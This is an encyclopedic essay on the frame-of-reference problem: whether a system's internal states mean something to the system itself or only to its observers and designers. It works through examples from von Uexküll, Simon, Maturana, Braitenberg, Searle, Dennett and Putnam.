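# The frame-of-reference problem: what a system's internal states mean to the system and what they mean to its observers

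## The problem and the terms it needs

The frame-of-reference problem is the problem of distinguishing an observer's or designer's description of a system from whatever holds from the system's own point of view. It arises whenever someone explains the behavior of an animal, robot or computer program by saying that its internal states stand for things in the world. For example, a scientist recording from a rat's brain may find activity that varies with the rat's position in a maze, and conclude that the activity represents position. The scientist can use the activity to work out where the rat is, but the recording alone does not show whether the rat uses it that way.

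### A byte and a valve

Even a very small machine shows the difficulty. Suppose a steam tank's controller has one byte of memory, a row of eight bits, that now holds 01000001. Emory University's *What are those bits in memory*, a set of notes for programming students, uses this pattern. Under ASCII, the standard code that pairs bit patterns with letters and punctuation, the byte is the letter A. Under two's complement, a common code for positive and negative whole numbers, it is 65. A student who inspects the byte and its address cannot tell which it is without also knowing the type, meaning the code the programmer had in mind.

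In the controller, a sensor writes the byte 01000001 into memory when the pressure passes a certain level. A circuit compares the byte with a fixed pattern and opens the valve if they match. One engineer who prints out the memory may see the number 65, and another, using different software, may see the letter A. The controller doesn't use the byte as a number or a letter, and the valve opens whether or not anyone reads the memory.

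Even if the machine did more with the byte, its operations might not determine which reading is right. If a program adds one, the result is 01000010, which can be read as arithmetic, with 65 becoming 66. But 01000010 is also the ASCII code for B, so the same step can be read as moving one place along the alphabet, from A to B. Single circuits have the same ambiguity. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which classifies objections to the idea of conscious machines, describes a device that computes AND if zero volts stands for 0 and five volts for 1. If the labels are swapped, the same device, with the same voltages, computes OR.

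The textbook chapter *Binary and Data Representation*, from Dive into Systems, states that bits "have no inherent meaning" and leaves their interpretation to "programs or the people running them". People interpret a byte by applying a convention they have learned, whereas a program "interprets" it by doing one thing rather than another when the bits have a certain pattern. Much of the dispute over the frame-of-reference problem is about whether a program's behavior can give the bits a meaning of their own.

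The bits mean 65 to one engineer and A to the other because each uses a different convention. But the byte also appears when the pressure is high and opens the valve, so it may mean "the pressure is too high" or "open the valve", which neither engineer mentioned. Martínez (2025), in *Mental Representation*, an entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, distinguishes indicative content, which informs, from imperative content, which directs, and adds that some states have both. This third interpretation is at least related to how the controller works, but it also came from an observer, who supplied the words "pressure" and "valve".

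### The terms

A representation is an internal state that stands for something and can be right or wrong about it. Its content is what it stands for. If a pedestrian believes that a cab is approaching, the content of the belief is that a cab is approaching. Philosophers call the physical state that carries the content, if it carries any, the vehicle. In the controller, the vehicle is a row of electrical charges. The philosopher Frances Egan points out in *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation* that a representation has effects only through its vehicle. This is one reason the problem is hard. Someone who traces the controller's wiring from sensor to valve will find only charges and switches, not content as a further component.

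An observer is whoever describes or interprets the system from outside, and a designer is whoever built it. Pfeifer and Scheier (1998), in *Representation in Natural and Artificial Agents*, list both among the participants in any attempt to model a natural system, along with the creature under study, the artifact that models it and the environment. They note that the observer and designer are often the same person. This overlap makes it easy to confuse what a state means to the system with what it means to the observer. An engineer who labelled the byte PRESSURE_HIGH in the source code will see "pressure high" in it when looking at it again. Pfeifer and Scheier warn against mistaking an observer's description of behaviour for the mechanism that produces it.

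The name comes from the computer scientist William Clancey, who asked in *The Frame of Reference Problem in Cognitive Modeling* (1989) who owns the representations, "robot, designer, or observer". The frame-of-reference problem concerns whose description of the system one is giving. It is different from the frame problem in AI, which concerns what a system must work out about a changing world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* describes the latter as the problem of stating in logic what an action changes without also having to write out everything the action leaves the same, such as the fact that painting an object does not move it.

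An observer's reading is the content that an outside interpreter assigns to a state. Content for the system is the content a state has because of its role in the system, regardless of who observes it. Theories differ on what gives a state such content, and some philosophers doubt that any state has it. Tree rings can have an observer's reading without having content for the tree. A forester can read a tree's age from the rings in its stump, provided that no severe drought or fire interrupted its growth. But Martínez observes that nothing in the tree reads the rings, so they represent nothing to anything in the tree. Martínez applies the same thought to V4, a brain region whose activity many neuroscientists take to represent colour. If the scientists decide under which conditions that activity counts as accurate, they have a theory of what it represents for scientists, not the theory they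 wanted of what it represents for the system it belongs to.

Derived meaning is meaning that a thing has only because people interpret it or use it in a certain way. Dennett (1988), in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, illustrates it with an encyclopedia, which contains information about thousands of things, but only as a device that people made for their own use. Loading the text into a computer that answers typed questions changes little on this view, even if a naive user takes the machine for a person. In *Experience as Representation* the philosopher Fred Dretske treats thermometers and speedometers the same way: if people change how they use the instrument, they change what it represents, or leave it representing nothing. Dretske contrasts such cases with original representation, which does not get its power from anyone who already has intentions and purposes. (Philosophers often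 speak of derived and original "intentionality", their word for being about something.)

The readings 65 and A are plainly derived. "The pressure is too high" is harder to classify, because the byte's role in the controller supports it but an engineer gave the byte that role. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) quotes a remark by the philosopher John Searle that applies here: "our tools are extensions of our purposes". *Software Agents with Concerns of their Own* (2015) reports a stronger claim by critics of AI, that whatever looks meaningful in a machine's behaviour is in the observer's head. The demand for a machine whose symbols connect to the world without people supplying the connection became known as the symbol grounding problem, after a 1990 paper by Stevan Harnad.

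### Why error matters

If there is no fire, a belief that there is one is mistaken, but smoke is not, even though smoke is correlated with fire. Most theorists use this difference as a test for representation. They hold that a state that could never be wrong about a thing is at best correlated with it and does not represent it.

The test is harder to pass than it looks. Martínez considers a toy theory, which nobody holds, on which a state represents whatever causes it. Suppose a red wall and a white wall under a hidden red lamp cause the same state in a viewer. On the toy theory, the state means "red wall, or white wall in red light", so it is true both times. Similarly, if damp wiring sometimes sets the controller's byte when the pressure is normal, the theory implies that the byte means "high pressure or damp wiring" and is never wrong. An engineer would call the damp-wiring case a false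 alarm, but only by comparing it with what someone installed the sensor to do. To say that the controller has made an error of its own, we need a standard that does not come from the engineer.

More precise measurements of correlation do not supply that standard. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, gives the example of a person wearing prism glasses that flip the incoming image. At first the wearer reaches to the left for things on the right. We would naturally say that the wearer's visual system misrepresents where things are. Yet its internal states depend on the scene as reliably as those of someone without the glasses, and carry just as much information about it. The error shows up only when we look at how the wearer uses that information.

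For this reason *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) sets three conditions for a state to represent something: the state carries information about the thing, the system uses that information, and the state could misrepresent the thing. The paper describes a hypothetical neural network that almost matches a simple algorithm but treats two different inputs as the same, and so gives a wrong label. It seems natural to say that the network misrepresents the inputs, and this seems to help explain the wrong label. But the label is wrong by the standard of the task people trained the network on, so the example leaves open whether a network can have a standard of its own.

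### Three questions about one state

Discussions of what a state means often fail to separate what an observer can read from the state, what the system uses it for, and whether the system experiences anything. Evidence about one of these can be very weak evidence about the others.

A state in a rat's brain might carry detailed information about the texture of the maze walls, but that information doesn't matter to a rat that is only looking for the way out. Baker and colleagues separate four properties that a state may have: it carries information, the information is relevant to the animal's goals, the information is in a format that other parts of the brain could use, and those parts do use it. A state can have the first three properties and still have no effect on the rest of the brain. What an observer can read from a state also depends on the observer's equipment. Baker and colleagues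 give the example of an encrypted file, which one could say represents its original contents only for someone who has the key and the means to use it.

One can test whether a system uses a state by changing the state and watching what happens. If an engineer flips one bit of the byte and the valve stays shut, the controller was using the byte. This does not yet settle the byte's content, because "the pressure is too high" and "open the valve" both fit the result. Similarly, researchers have known for decades, as Baker and colleagues recount, that a region of the frog's brain responds to moving dark spots and directs the frog's strike at prey, but they still disagree about what its activity represents.

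Experience is a separate matter. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of AI researchers and the public, defined it for respondents as the ability to experience the world from a single point of view, including perceiving and feeling, so that there is "something it is like to be that AI system". The valve controller uses its byte, but hardly anyone would infer from this that it feels the pressure.

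### Four senses of "point of view"

That definition depends on the phrase "point of view", which people also usually use to state the frame-of-reference problem. The phrase has at least four senses, and a system can have a point of view in some of them but not in others.

A system's point of view can mean its sensory access, which is what reaches it through its own sensors as opposed to what an onlooker can see. Pfeifer and Scheier use this sense when they ask what the world looks like to a robot that gets all its information through its own sensory system. The valve controller has a point of view in this thin sense. It receives a signal from one sensor and has no direct access to the tank or the steam.

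A state's meaning to the system can refer to how the system uses that state. In this sense, there are only two conditions for a pressure controller, one in which it opens the valve and one in which it doesn't, however many pressures an engineer can read on a gauge.

A third sense concerns needs. Things go well or badly for a hungry animal, and food matters to it whether or not an observer takes an interest. A burst steam tank is bad for the owner and anyone nearby, but on most views it is not bad for the controller.

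Finally, the phrase can mean experience, as it does in the survey.

Researchers who build artificial agents move among these senses, sometimes on purpose. *Same World, Differently Given* (2026), which describes an agent whose past experience feeds back into its perception, defines "perspective" explicitly because cognitive science uses the word in several ways. In that paper it means the agent's accumulated stance, which affects how its world appears to it, not the ability to grasp someone else's viewpoint. *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent* (2026) moves from access to experience. Its agent has no direct access to the state of its own body, so it infers its needs from the signals it receives, and it can infer them wrongly. The paper calls these inferences subjective because they belong to the agent's own internal perspective, and concludes that the agent could on this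 basis have subjective experiences. Because the agent can be mistaken about its own body, it does have a point of view in the senses of access and use, and perhaps of need. The step to experience requires the further premise that such inference is enough for feeling, which someone who accepts everything else can still reject.

### Three answers

On one view, something about the system itself must fix what its states represent. This could be its causal links to the world, its history, or the way its parts use the state. Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, defends this kind of realism about the brain. One part of the position is that content is "not simply derived from our own interpretive activities". A realist can accept that the byte in the controller has only derived meaning, but holds that some states, at least in brains, also have meaning that is not derived, and that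 scientists can be wrong about what that meaning is.

Egan holds that readings from outside are legitimate when they help to explain something. The vehicles are real and have causal effects, but content is a "gloss" that theorists add for their own purposes. Egan's main example is again the frog. A biologist explaining the frog's place in its environment may say that the state that triggers the tongue represents a fly, while someone explaining how the frog's visual mechanisms work may prefer "small dark moving thing", and neither is mistaken. But nobody could justify reading a system's states as stock prices unless those states tracked the market. In *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, a summary of a later book, Egan adds that a state is accurate or inaccurate only relative to such a gloss. Heemskerk treats Egan's argument as a challenge to realism and says that, on Egan's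 view, the gloss is a way of marketing one's research, governed only by pragmatic principles.

The third answer is that neither people nor machines have content apart from interpretation. Nearly everyone in the debate accepts that no deeper fact settles what a vending machine's state really means, and Dennett says the same of human thoughts. His position is close to Egan's and differs mostly in emphasis. Egan is chiefly concerned with what a gloss does for a scientific explanation, while Dennett is chiefly concerned with denying that a person's mental states have a real meaning beyond the best interpretation of them. Dennett regarded this as his basic disagreement with Searle and the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who held that human minds have original meaning and artifacts do not. The camps overlap, however, because Dennett counted Ruth Millikan as an ally, and her account of content in terms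 of biological function founded what is now the most popular programme for saying what fixes content from the system's side.

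## Early versions of the idea, 1934–1987

Clancey named the frame-of-reference problem in 1989, but several biologists and an economist had already described it. They mostly used small examples, some real and some imagined, which do not all support the same conclusion.

### The tick's three cues

In *A Foray into the Worlds of Animals and Humans*, the biologist Jakob von Uexküll (1934) used the German word *Umwelt*, or "environment", for the world as a particular animal perceives it and acts on it. An animal's Umwelt consists of its perception world, which is everything it perceives, and its effect world, which is everything it does. His best-known example is the female tick, which takes one large meal of blood, lays her eggs and dies. She has no eyes and cannot hear. After mating, she uses her light-sensitive skin to guide her up a bush and waits at the tip of a twig.

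The tick waits until she smells butyric acid, which the skin glands of all mammals give off, then lets go and falls. If she lands on a mammal, the touch of its hair replaces the smell as her cue and starts her running about. When she comes to a bare patch of skin, its warmth replaces the touch and she begins to bore. The tick responds to a smell, a touch and a temperature in turn, where a person in the wood would see a deer as a single animal with a shape, a colour and a gait.

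Von Uexküll accepted that one could describe all this as three reflexes, each with a chemical or physical trigger, but he thought this description missed the real problem. A mammal's body affects its surroundings in hundreds of ways, but only three matter to the tick, and nobody could find out which three by studying the mammal alone.

*A Stroll Through the Worlds of Animals and Men*, an older translation of the book, also describes how the tick can go wrong. If she lands on something cold, she has missed her prey and has to climb up again. If an experimenter offers her an artificial membrane with warm fluid behind it, she pierces the membrane and drinks whatever the fluid is, because she has no sense of taste. Unlike the cold landing, the wrong fluid doesn't change what she does next, and only the experimenter can tell that anything is wrong. Saying that the tick "took the fluid for blood"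 relies on a distinction that she cannot draw. She might still be wrong by a standard of her own, such as what her feeding behaviour evolved to do, but establishing that requires a theory of content.

Something similar is true of animals with much richer senses. In *Agent-Based Modelling and the Environmental Complexity Thesis*, Seth recounts how the ethologist Konrad Lorenz grouped a mother duck's many activities with her young under the label "parenting", then found that quite different stimuli triggered the different activities. These stimuli have the duckling in common only for an observer who sees it as one object.

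Von Uexküll recorded that butyric acid works as a cue for the tick, but did not ask how it smells to the tick. To that extent his method deals with access and use and leaves experience aside. But he also wanted to show that animals are subjects rather than machines, and his argument for this is weaker. A bell's clapper rings the bell only if it swings in a certain way, and it reacts to heat or acid like any other piece of metal. A muscle, by contrast, contracts whatever stimulates it, and pressure on the optic nerve produces a sensation of light just as light does. Von Uexküll inferred that every living cell perceives and acts. However, the steam controller's valve also opens in the same way whether high pressure or damp wiring has set the byte, and few people would call the controller a subject.

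Von Uexküll's remarks about observers have lasted better. When a naturalist looks at a tick in a forest clearing, the clearing is part of the naturalist's own Umwelt. To work out the tick's Umwelt, the naturalist has to find which things serve the tick as cues. Von Uexküll took this too far when he discussed some ticks that a zoological institute in Rostock had kept alive, unfed, for eighteen years, and concluded that there can be no time without a living subject. If the ticks registered none of those years, that shows only that time plays no part in a waiting tick's world, since the staff in Rostock still counted them.

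### The ant on the beach

The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon examined a different mistake, inferring a complicated mechanism from complicated behaviour. In *The Psychology of Thinking*, a chapter of his book *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1969), Simon watches an ant walk home across a beach. To avoid reading human purposes into the ant, he sketches its path, a string of irregular, angled segments, and shows the unlabelled sketch to a friend. The friend might take it for the track of an expert skier on a rocky slope, a boat beating upwind between islands, or a student's search for a proof in geometry.

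The ant needs very little of the skill or thought that these guesses imply. It knows roughly where its nest is but cannot see far ahead, so it deals with each obstacle when it gets there. Simon suggests that a robot of the same size could do much the same with a few rules, such as climbing steep slopes at an angle and going round whatever it cannot cross. He concludes that the complexity of the path is "really a complexity in the surface of the beach". Ants are complex at the level of cells and molecules, but Simon thinks most of this detail may be irrelevant to how an ant crosses a beach.

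Rolf Pfeifer used the ant to introduce the frame-of-reference problem. In *Symbols, patterns, and behavior*, he points out that an observer who has the ant's path as a line on paper may suppose that the ant has something similar in its head and follows it as a plan. But the ant may have only a rule like "if the obstacle sensor on the left is active, turn right", and the reverse for the other side. Pfeifer's Zurich laboratory later built robots to test the distinction.

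Simon's wording overstates the beach's role. Pfeifer and Scheier keep the beach, the starting point and the rules the same, but make the ant 100 times larger. The giant ant walks more or less straight, because the old obstacles no longer get in its way and its sensors are too coarse to detect them. Since the beach has not changed, the winding path must depend on the ant's rules and body as well. Pfeifer and Scheier add that, conversely, behavior that looks simple can require a complex mechanism, as moving a hand in a straight line does.

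The example shows that complicated behaviour is poor evidence of a complicated mechanism, but it leaves open whether the ant has representations. A rule for turning away from obstacles would keep an ant out of puddles but would not get it home. Simon also gives the ant a "general sense of where home lies", without explaining how this sense works. Desert ants keep a running estimate of the nest's direction and distance, and the state that carries this estimate is a good candidate for a representation.

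Simon then replaced "ant" with "man" and proposed that people, too, are quite simple as behaving systems. People remember a great deal, so he preferred to count memory as part of the environment to which a person adapts. This makes the hypothesis easier to defend, but it also makes a system's simplicity depend partly on where someone draws its boundary.

### The submarine navigator

The biologist Humberto Maturana included the person who draws such boundaries in his theory. In *Biology of Cognition*, he wrote that "anything said is said by an observer" (Maturana, 1970). An observer can look at both an organism and its surroundings and relate the two, which the organism cannot do. Maturana therefore distinguished an organism's niche, which is all the kinds of interaction it can enter into, from the environment, which is all those the observer can enter into. The two only partly overlap, and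 some of the niche may be inaccessible to the observer.

Maturana gave the example of a pilot who lands in complete darkness, using only the instruments. When friends congratulate the pilot on a perfect landing, the pilot is bewildered, having only kept some readings within limits. This is a little hard to believe, since any real pilot knows what a landing is. A later version in *The Tree of Knowledge* (1987), which Maturana wrote with Francisco Varela, avoids this problem. Its navigator has spent a whole life inside a submarine and is perfectly trained in its controls. People on the shore see the submarine surface and radio their congratulations on how well the navigator avoided the reefs. The navigator doesn't know what reefs are, or what it is to surface, and has only moved levers, turned knobs and maintained certain relations between dials, in a familiar order.

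Maturana and Varela accept two ways of describing the submarine. One can follow its internal states or its movements among the reefs, and neither description needs the other. Only an observer can relate the two. The observer goes wrong by switching between them without noticing and supposing that the match between a dial and a reef is part of how the submarine works. Maturana and Varela call avoiding this mistake "logical accounting". They also draw a much stronger conclusion, that nervous systems do not work with representations of the world at all. In their view, talk of representations helps people communicate but has no value as scientific explanation.

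Maturana's earlier essay has another example that supports part of this. Two teams of thirteen workers each build a house. One team has a leader and a full set of plans. In the other, each worker has a copy of the same book, which contains only instructions for what to do in a given position relative to the other workers, with no mention of houses, pipes or windows. Nobody on the second team ever needs to know that the result is a house. Maturana held that genes and nervous systems are like the second team's book. The example illustrates how a process can reliably produce something without containing a description of it. However, someone who knew about houses presumably wrote the book, so the example doesn't show how such instructions could arise without a designer.

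The submarine story illustrates how people can accurately describe what a system does in terms that play no part in what goes on inside it. The people on shore are right that the submarine avoided the reefs, but they cannot infer from this that the navigator thought about reefs or even had the concept of a reef.

The stronger conclusion assumes that if the navigator knows nothing of reefs, then nothing in the submarine represents them. Suppose that one dial shows the distance to the nearest solid object, and that the navigator turns a knob whenever the needle drops. The needle carries information about reefs, the submarine's course depends on it, and a faulty sensor could make it wrong and run the submarine aground. By the three conditions set out earlier (information, use and possible error), the needle is a fair candidate for representing the distance to a reef, whatever the navigator believes.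 The navigator is only one part of the submarine and may not know what the needle does for the submarine as a whole.

Maturana and Varela would reply that they can explain the submarine's success without representations. On their account, a living system fits its surroundings because of its history of interactions with them, which they call structural coupling. (Varela later helped develop this idea into enactivism, which ties having a point of view to being alive.) But a critic can accept this history and use it to argue that the system does have representations, since on some theories of content a state's history helps explain what it represents. Also, if everything said is said by an observer, that includes the statement that there are only correlations between dials inside the submarine. Maturana accepted that the observer is a living system with the same limits as any other, but then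 the inside description has no special authority over the outside one.

### Braitenberg's vehicles

Pfeifer and Scheier concede that a scientist who explains an ant by a rule has only described the ant. They think robots are different because the builder made the mechanism and does not have to guess at it. Simon had already mentioned Grey Walter's electromechanical "turtle", which explored a surface and returned to its nest to recharge. The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg took full advantage of knowing the mechanism in *Vehicles* (1984), a short book of thought experiments about imaginary machines.

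One of the simplest vehicles has two wheels, each with its own motor, and two light sensors at the front. Each sensor is wired to the motor on the opposite side, and that wheel's speed equals the sensor's reading. Suppose a lamp stands ahead and to the left, and the left sensor reads 3 and the right sensor 1. The right wheel then turns at speed 3 and the left wheel at speed 1, so the vehicle swings left, towards the lamp. Once it faces the lamp from closer up, both sensors might read 4. The vehicle then drives straight at the lamp at speed 4, twice its earlier average of 2. To onlookers it seems aggressive, as if it wanted to destroy the lamp.

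Small changes to the wiring make the vehicle seem to have a different temperament. The table compares three versions of the vehicle, all with readings of 3 on the left and 1 on the right.

| Wiring | Left wheel | Right wheel | What the vehicle does | What onlookers see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossed: speed equals the opposite sensor's reading | 1 | 3 | Turns towards the lamp and speeds up | Aggression |
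| Uncrossed: speed equals the same side's reading | 3 | 1 | Turns away and slows down in the dark | Fear |
| Uncrossed: speed equals 4 minus the same side's reading | 1 | 3 | Turns towards the lamp, slows down and stops near it | Love |

The aggressive and loving vehicles have the same wheel speeds at this moment despite their different wiring, so someone who watched only the turn could not tell them apart. Watching for longer would help, because at readings of 4 and 4 one vehicle is at its fastest and the other has stopped. But Braitenberg held that observation from outside can never identify the mechanism for certain, since many mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. It is easier to build a machine that behaves in an interesting way than to work out from its behaviour how it is built. He called this the law of uphill analysis and downhill invention. He also thought that people who analyse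 a machine from outside tend to overestimate its complexity, because analysis takes so much more effort than invention.

The vehicles are better evidence for this than Simon's ant, since anyone can check the arithmetic and see that no part of the wiring corresponds to aggression. But the check requires a wiring diagram, and sometimes no one has drawn one. In a later chapter, Braitenberg imagines people copying vehicles in a hurry and making mistakes. The copies that happen to work well survive, including some whose wiring no one understands.

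A designer who knows exactly how a machine is built can still be wrong about what its states mean to the machine. The programmer of a simulated world may label one pixel a food pill and another a creature, but Peschl and Riegler (1999), in *Does Representation Need Reality?*, observe that the pill need not be food from the creature's perspective. Riegler calls this fault the "PacMan syndrome". Because a person has already sorted the things in the simulated world into food and enemies, the model cannot explain how anything comes to be food for a creature.

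## Does meaning belong to the system or to its interpreter? The dispute since 1980

A programmer who labels a pixel "food" gives it a meaning from outside. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) argued that the same is true of every symbol a computer handles, however intelligent the program seems. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, he was arguing against functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by its causal role and not by the neurons or transistors that play that role.

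### The Chinese room

Searle took his example from Roger Schank's group at Yale, whose programs answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. If someone asks whether the man ate the hamburger, the program answers no, although the story doesn't state this. It can answer because it stores general information about restaurants, which Schank called a script. Supporters of what Searle called "strong AI" held that such a program literally understands the story.

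Searle imagined doing the program's job by hand. He sits locked in a room, knowing no Chinese. People outside pass him three batches of Chinese writing and rules in English for matching the symbols by shape. He follows the rules to work out which symbols to hand back. Unknown to him, the people outside call the batches a script, a story and some questions, and they call what he hands back "answers". In time, these answers look as good from outside as a native speaker's, and as good as the answers he gives to questions about English stories. But he understands only the English stories. He has done everything the computer does, so Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding.

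The frame-of-reference problem arises here because only the people outside know that the symbols are a story and some questions. In Searle's terms, a program has syntax (rules for handling symbols by their shape) but no semantics (what the symbols stand for). If a user types "2 plus 2 equals?", the computer prints "4", but only the user takes this to be about numbers.

The man in the room is in much the same position as the submarine navigator, but Searle, unlike Maturana and Varela, held that human thoughts have meaning and programs lack it. He accepted that machines can think, since he counted brains as machines. In his view, meaning depends on the causal powers of brains, much as lactation depends on a particular biochemistry. He argued that simulating a brain doesn't produce understanding, just as simulating a rainstorm doesn't get anyone wet. He allowed that Martians made of different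 stuff might have the necessary causal powers too, but he didn't say which powers those are, so his account gives little help in deciding whether an unfamiliar system has them.

### The systems reply and the robot reply

Many of Searle's critics replied that the man is only one part of the system, and that the whole system, including the rules, the scratch paper and the stored symbols, could understand Chinese even if he doesn't. Searle answered that the man could memorise everything, do the work in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese, so the system wouldn't either.

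This last step does not follow. A part can have a property that the whole lacks, so the memorised program might understand Chinese even though the man, who speaks only English, does not. Searle argued more convincingly that the only reason to think the program understands Chinese is that it produces the right outputs, and that the two sides disagree about whether this is enough. He added that his stomach also processes information under some description. He answered the objection that stomachs take in food, not information, by saying that the Chinese symbols aren't information to the man either, and that observers could treat food as information if they liked. This reply assumes that observers can find a program in almost anything, which the philosopher Hilary Putnam later tried to prove.

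According to the robot reply, the program would understand if it controlled a robot that could see with a camera and move about. Searle pointed out that anyone who makes this reply concedes that handling symbols is not enough, because the reply adds causal connections with the world. He then imagined himself inside the robot, where some of the Chinese symbols come from the camera and some of those he hands out move the robot's legs. He knows none of this and understands no more than before.

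This answer is weaker, because the man is a component of the robot and need not know what its states are for. In the same way, the needle on a submarine's dial could represent the distance to a reef whatever the navigator believed. (Harnad later used Searle's argument to pose the symbol grounding problem, and looked to a robot's senses for part of the solution.)

In both answers, Searle tests for meaning by asking what the man understands. Dennett warns against confusing what a state means for an organism with what the organism can recognise about that meaning. A newly hatched cuckoo rolls the other eggs out of the nest. It surely has no idea that they would become competitors, but Dennett holds that getting rid of competitors is still what the behaviour means for the cuckoo. If Dennett is right, the man's ignorance shows only that he does not understand Chinese, and the symbols could still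 mean something for the robot.

### Dennett's intentional stance

Searle thought that whether something has a mind must be a fact about the thing itself. Otherwise, he wrote, observers could treat people as mindless and hurricanes as having minds. He was responding to the computer scientist John McCarthy, who had written that even thermostats can be said to have beliefs. For Searle, people's thoughts have original meaning, while thermostats and computers have at most derived meaning.

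In *Why I'm Not a Content Pragmatist*, Neander counts meaning as original if it does not come even partly from something else that already has meaning. Original meaning could be a basic feature of the universe or arise from natural facts that do not involve meaning.

Dennett denied that human thoughts have original meaning in any sense that machines could not share. He held that we attribute beliefs by taking the "intentional stance": we work out what a system ought to believe and want, given its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. For example, someone playing a chess computer usually can't follow its circuits, but can predict that it will capture an undefended queen. If the stance reliably yields predictions that would be hard to get in any other way, Dennett saw no further question about whether the system really has beliefs.

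### The two-bitser

Dennett's main example is a soft-drink machine with a device that accepts US quarters. He calls the device a "two-bitser", after the American slang for a quarter, and uses "Q" for the state it enters when it accepts a coin. Some worthless slugs also put it into state Q. We call these cases mistakes only because the people who built and use the machine want it to detect quarters.

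Now suppose a soft-drink company in Panama installs the two-bitser to detect quarter-balboas. Standard vending machines can't tell US quarters from the quarter-balboas that Panama issued between 1966 and 1984, because American mints struck both from the same metal stock. The device works exactly as before, but different cases now count as mistakes.

| What goes into the slot | State of the device | In the United States | In Panama |
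|---|---|---|---|
| US quarter | Q | Correct | Mistake |
| Quarter-balboa | Q | Mistake | Correct |
| A slug that fools the device | Q | Mistake | Mistake |

Dennett argues that the meaning of the device's state Q depends on whether someone chose the device for its ability to detect quarter-balboas. If it reached Panama by accident, its first acceptance of a quarter-balboa would mean nothing, though later ones could mean "quarter-balboa" once people had noticed it was useful and started using it. Searle and Fodor could accept all this, because they agree that the meaning of Q depends on people. They disagree with Dennett when he applies the same rules to people.

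Dennett imagines that Jones looks at a horse and thinks "horse". Someone then takes Jones to a planet where the animals that look like horses are a different species, which Dennett calls "schmorses". When Jones sees one, does he wrongly think it is a horse, or rightly think it is a schmorse? Believers in original meaning hold that there must be a fact about which thought Jones has, even if nobody can discover it. Dennett thinks there may be no such fact.

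Dennett asks the reader to design a robot that will protect a sleeping person until 2401. The robot has to find energy, avoid danger and perhaps form alliances with other robots. It makes its own plans, some of which may go against the sleeper's interests, and it can report on its internal states. Anyone who holds that artifacts have only derived meaning must say the same of this robot. Dennett then points out that, on Richard Dawkins's account of evolution, people are also survival machines, built by natural selection to preserve their genes. He concludes that if the robot's meaning is derived, ours is too.

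The comparison is less damaging to original meaning than Dennett suggests. He admits that natural selection has no foresight and represents nothing. So any meaning that comes from natural selection is original by Neander's definition, because it does not come from something that already has meaning. Dretske thought that even the robot could acquire original meaning by learning from its surroundings.

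A different part of Dennett's argument survives this objection. Natural selection leaves no written specification, so more than one account of what it selected a state for may fit all the facts. Many animals, including fish, have visual mechanisms that respond strongly to left-right symmetry. Braitenberg suggested that, in nature, a symmetrical pattern usually means another animal is facing the viewer. A fish's detector might therefore signal "symmetrical pattern", "something is looking at you" or "predator". Dennett holds that if the detector's normal use doesn't settle which of these it signals, nothing else does.

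### Why the stance is not arbitrary

According to *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, critics have attacked, often intemperately, the idea that intentionality depends on a stance people are free to adopt or not. If the stance is optional, it may seem that an observer could adopt it even towards a hurricane. Dennett answered this worry in "Real Patterns" (1991). An observer chooses whether to look for a pattern, but not whether it is there. He proposed that a pattern in data is real if it allows a description of the data that is shorter than a list of every item.

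His illustration is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on or off at each step according to fixed rules about their neighbours. One arrangement of five "on" cells, called a glider, reappears every four steps, one square further along a diagonal. Someone who has noticed this can predict that after 400 steps the glider will be 100 squares further along the diagonal if nothing gets in its way, whereas anyone else must apply the rules to every relevant cell 400 times. Because the shorter method works, the glider is not an arbitrary invention of the observer, even though the rules refer only to cells.

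Dennett thought that beliefs are real in roughly the sense that attributing beliefs and desires to people predicts a great deal of their behaviour with very little effort, whereas a meteorologist gains nothing by attributing desires to a hurricane. But two interpreters could attribute somewhat different beliefs to the same person, and each could predict most of what the person does while making different errors. Dennett accepted that there may be no fact about which of them is right. Prediction alone also can't settle the content of the two-bitser's states. The two-bitser is a coin detector that accepts both US quarters and Panamanian quarter-balboas, and interpreting its state as "quarter" or as "quarter-balboa" predicts exactly the same acceptances. To choose between these interpretations, Dennett has to appeal to what people chose the device for.

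### The stone that runs a program

Dennett's patterns limit what an observer can reasonably attribute to a system. Putnam argued in *Representation and Reality* (1988) that no such limit applies to programs, because every ordinary physical object runs every program of a certain simple kind. Searle similarly suggested in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992) that some pattern of molecular movements in the wall behind him matched the structure of the word processor WordStar.

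Putnam's proof works for any length of time, so a small version can cover just four minutes. In this version, a program always alternates between two states, A and B. A stone is never in exactly the same physical condition twice, because the radiation that reaches it keeps changing. We can call its conditions during the four minutes s1, s2, s3 and s4.

| Time | Condition of the stone | Observer's label |
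|---|---|---|
| 12:00–12:01 | s1 | A |
| 12:01–12:02 | s2 | B |
| 12:02–12:03 | s3 | A |
| 12:03–12:04 | s4 | B |

The observer has defined A as "s1 or s3" and B as "s2 or s4". Under these labels, the stone passes through A, B, A and B, as the program requires. If the observer instead labels the four conditions P, Q, R and S, the stone "runs" a program with four states. An observer who reads a byte as 65 or as the letter A is interpreting a state that the controller uses, but the stone's observer also decides which of its conditions count as the same state.

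This would be a serious problem for anyone who thinks that running the right program is enough to have a mind, because the stone would then have one. A program that takes inputs and gives outputs is harder to find in a stone. Putnam argued only that any system with the right inputs and outputs runs such a program, whatever happens inside it. Functionalism would then be no better than behaviourism, which considers only how a system responds.

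Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, replied that a program specifies both the sequence of states that occurs and what would have happened in other circumstances. The stone does not meet this requirement even for the transitions it makes, because a cloud passing over at 12:01 might have left it in a condition other than s2, for which the observer has no label.

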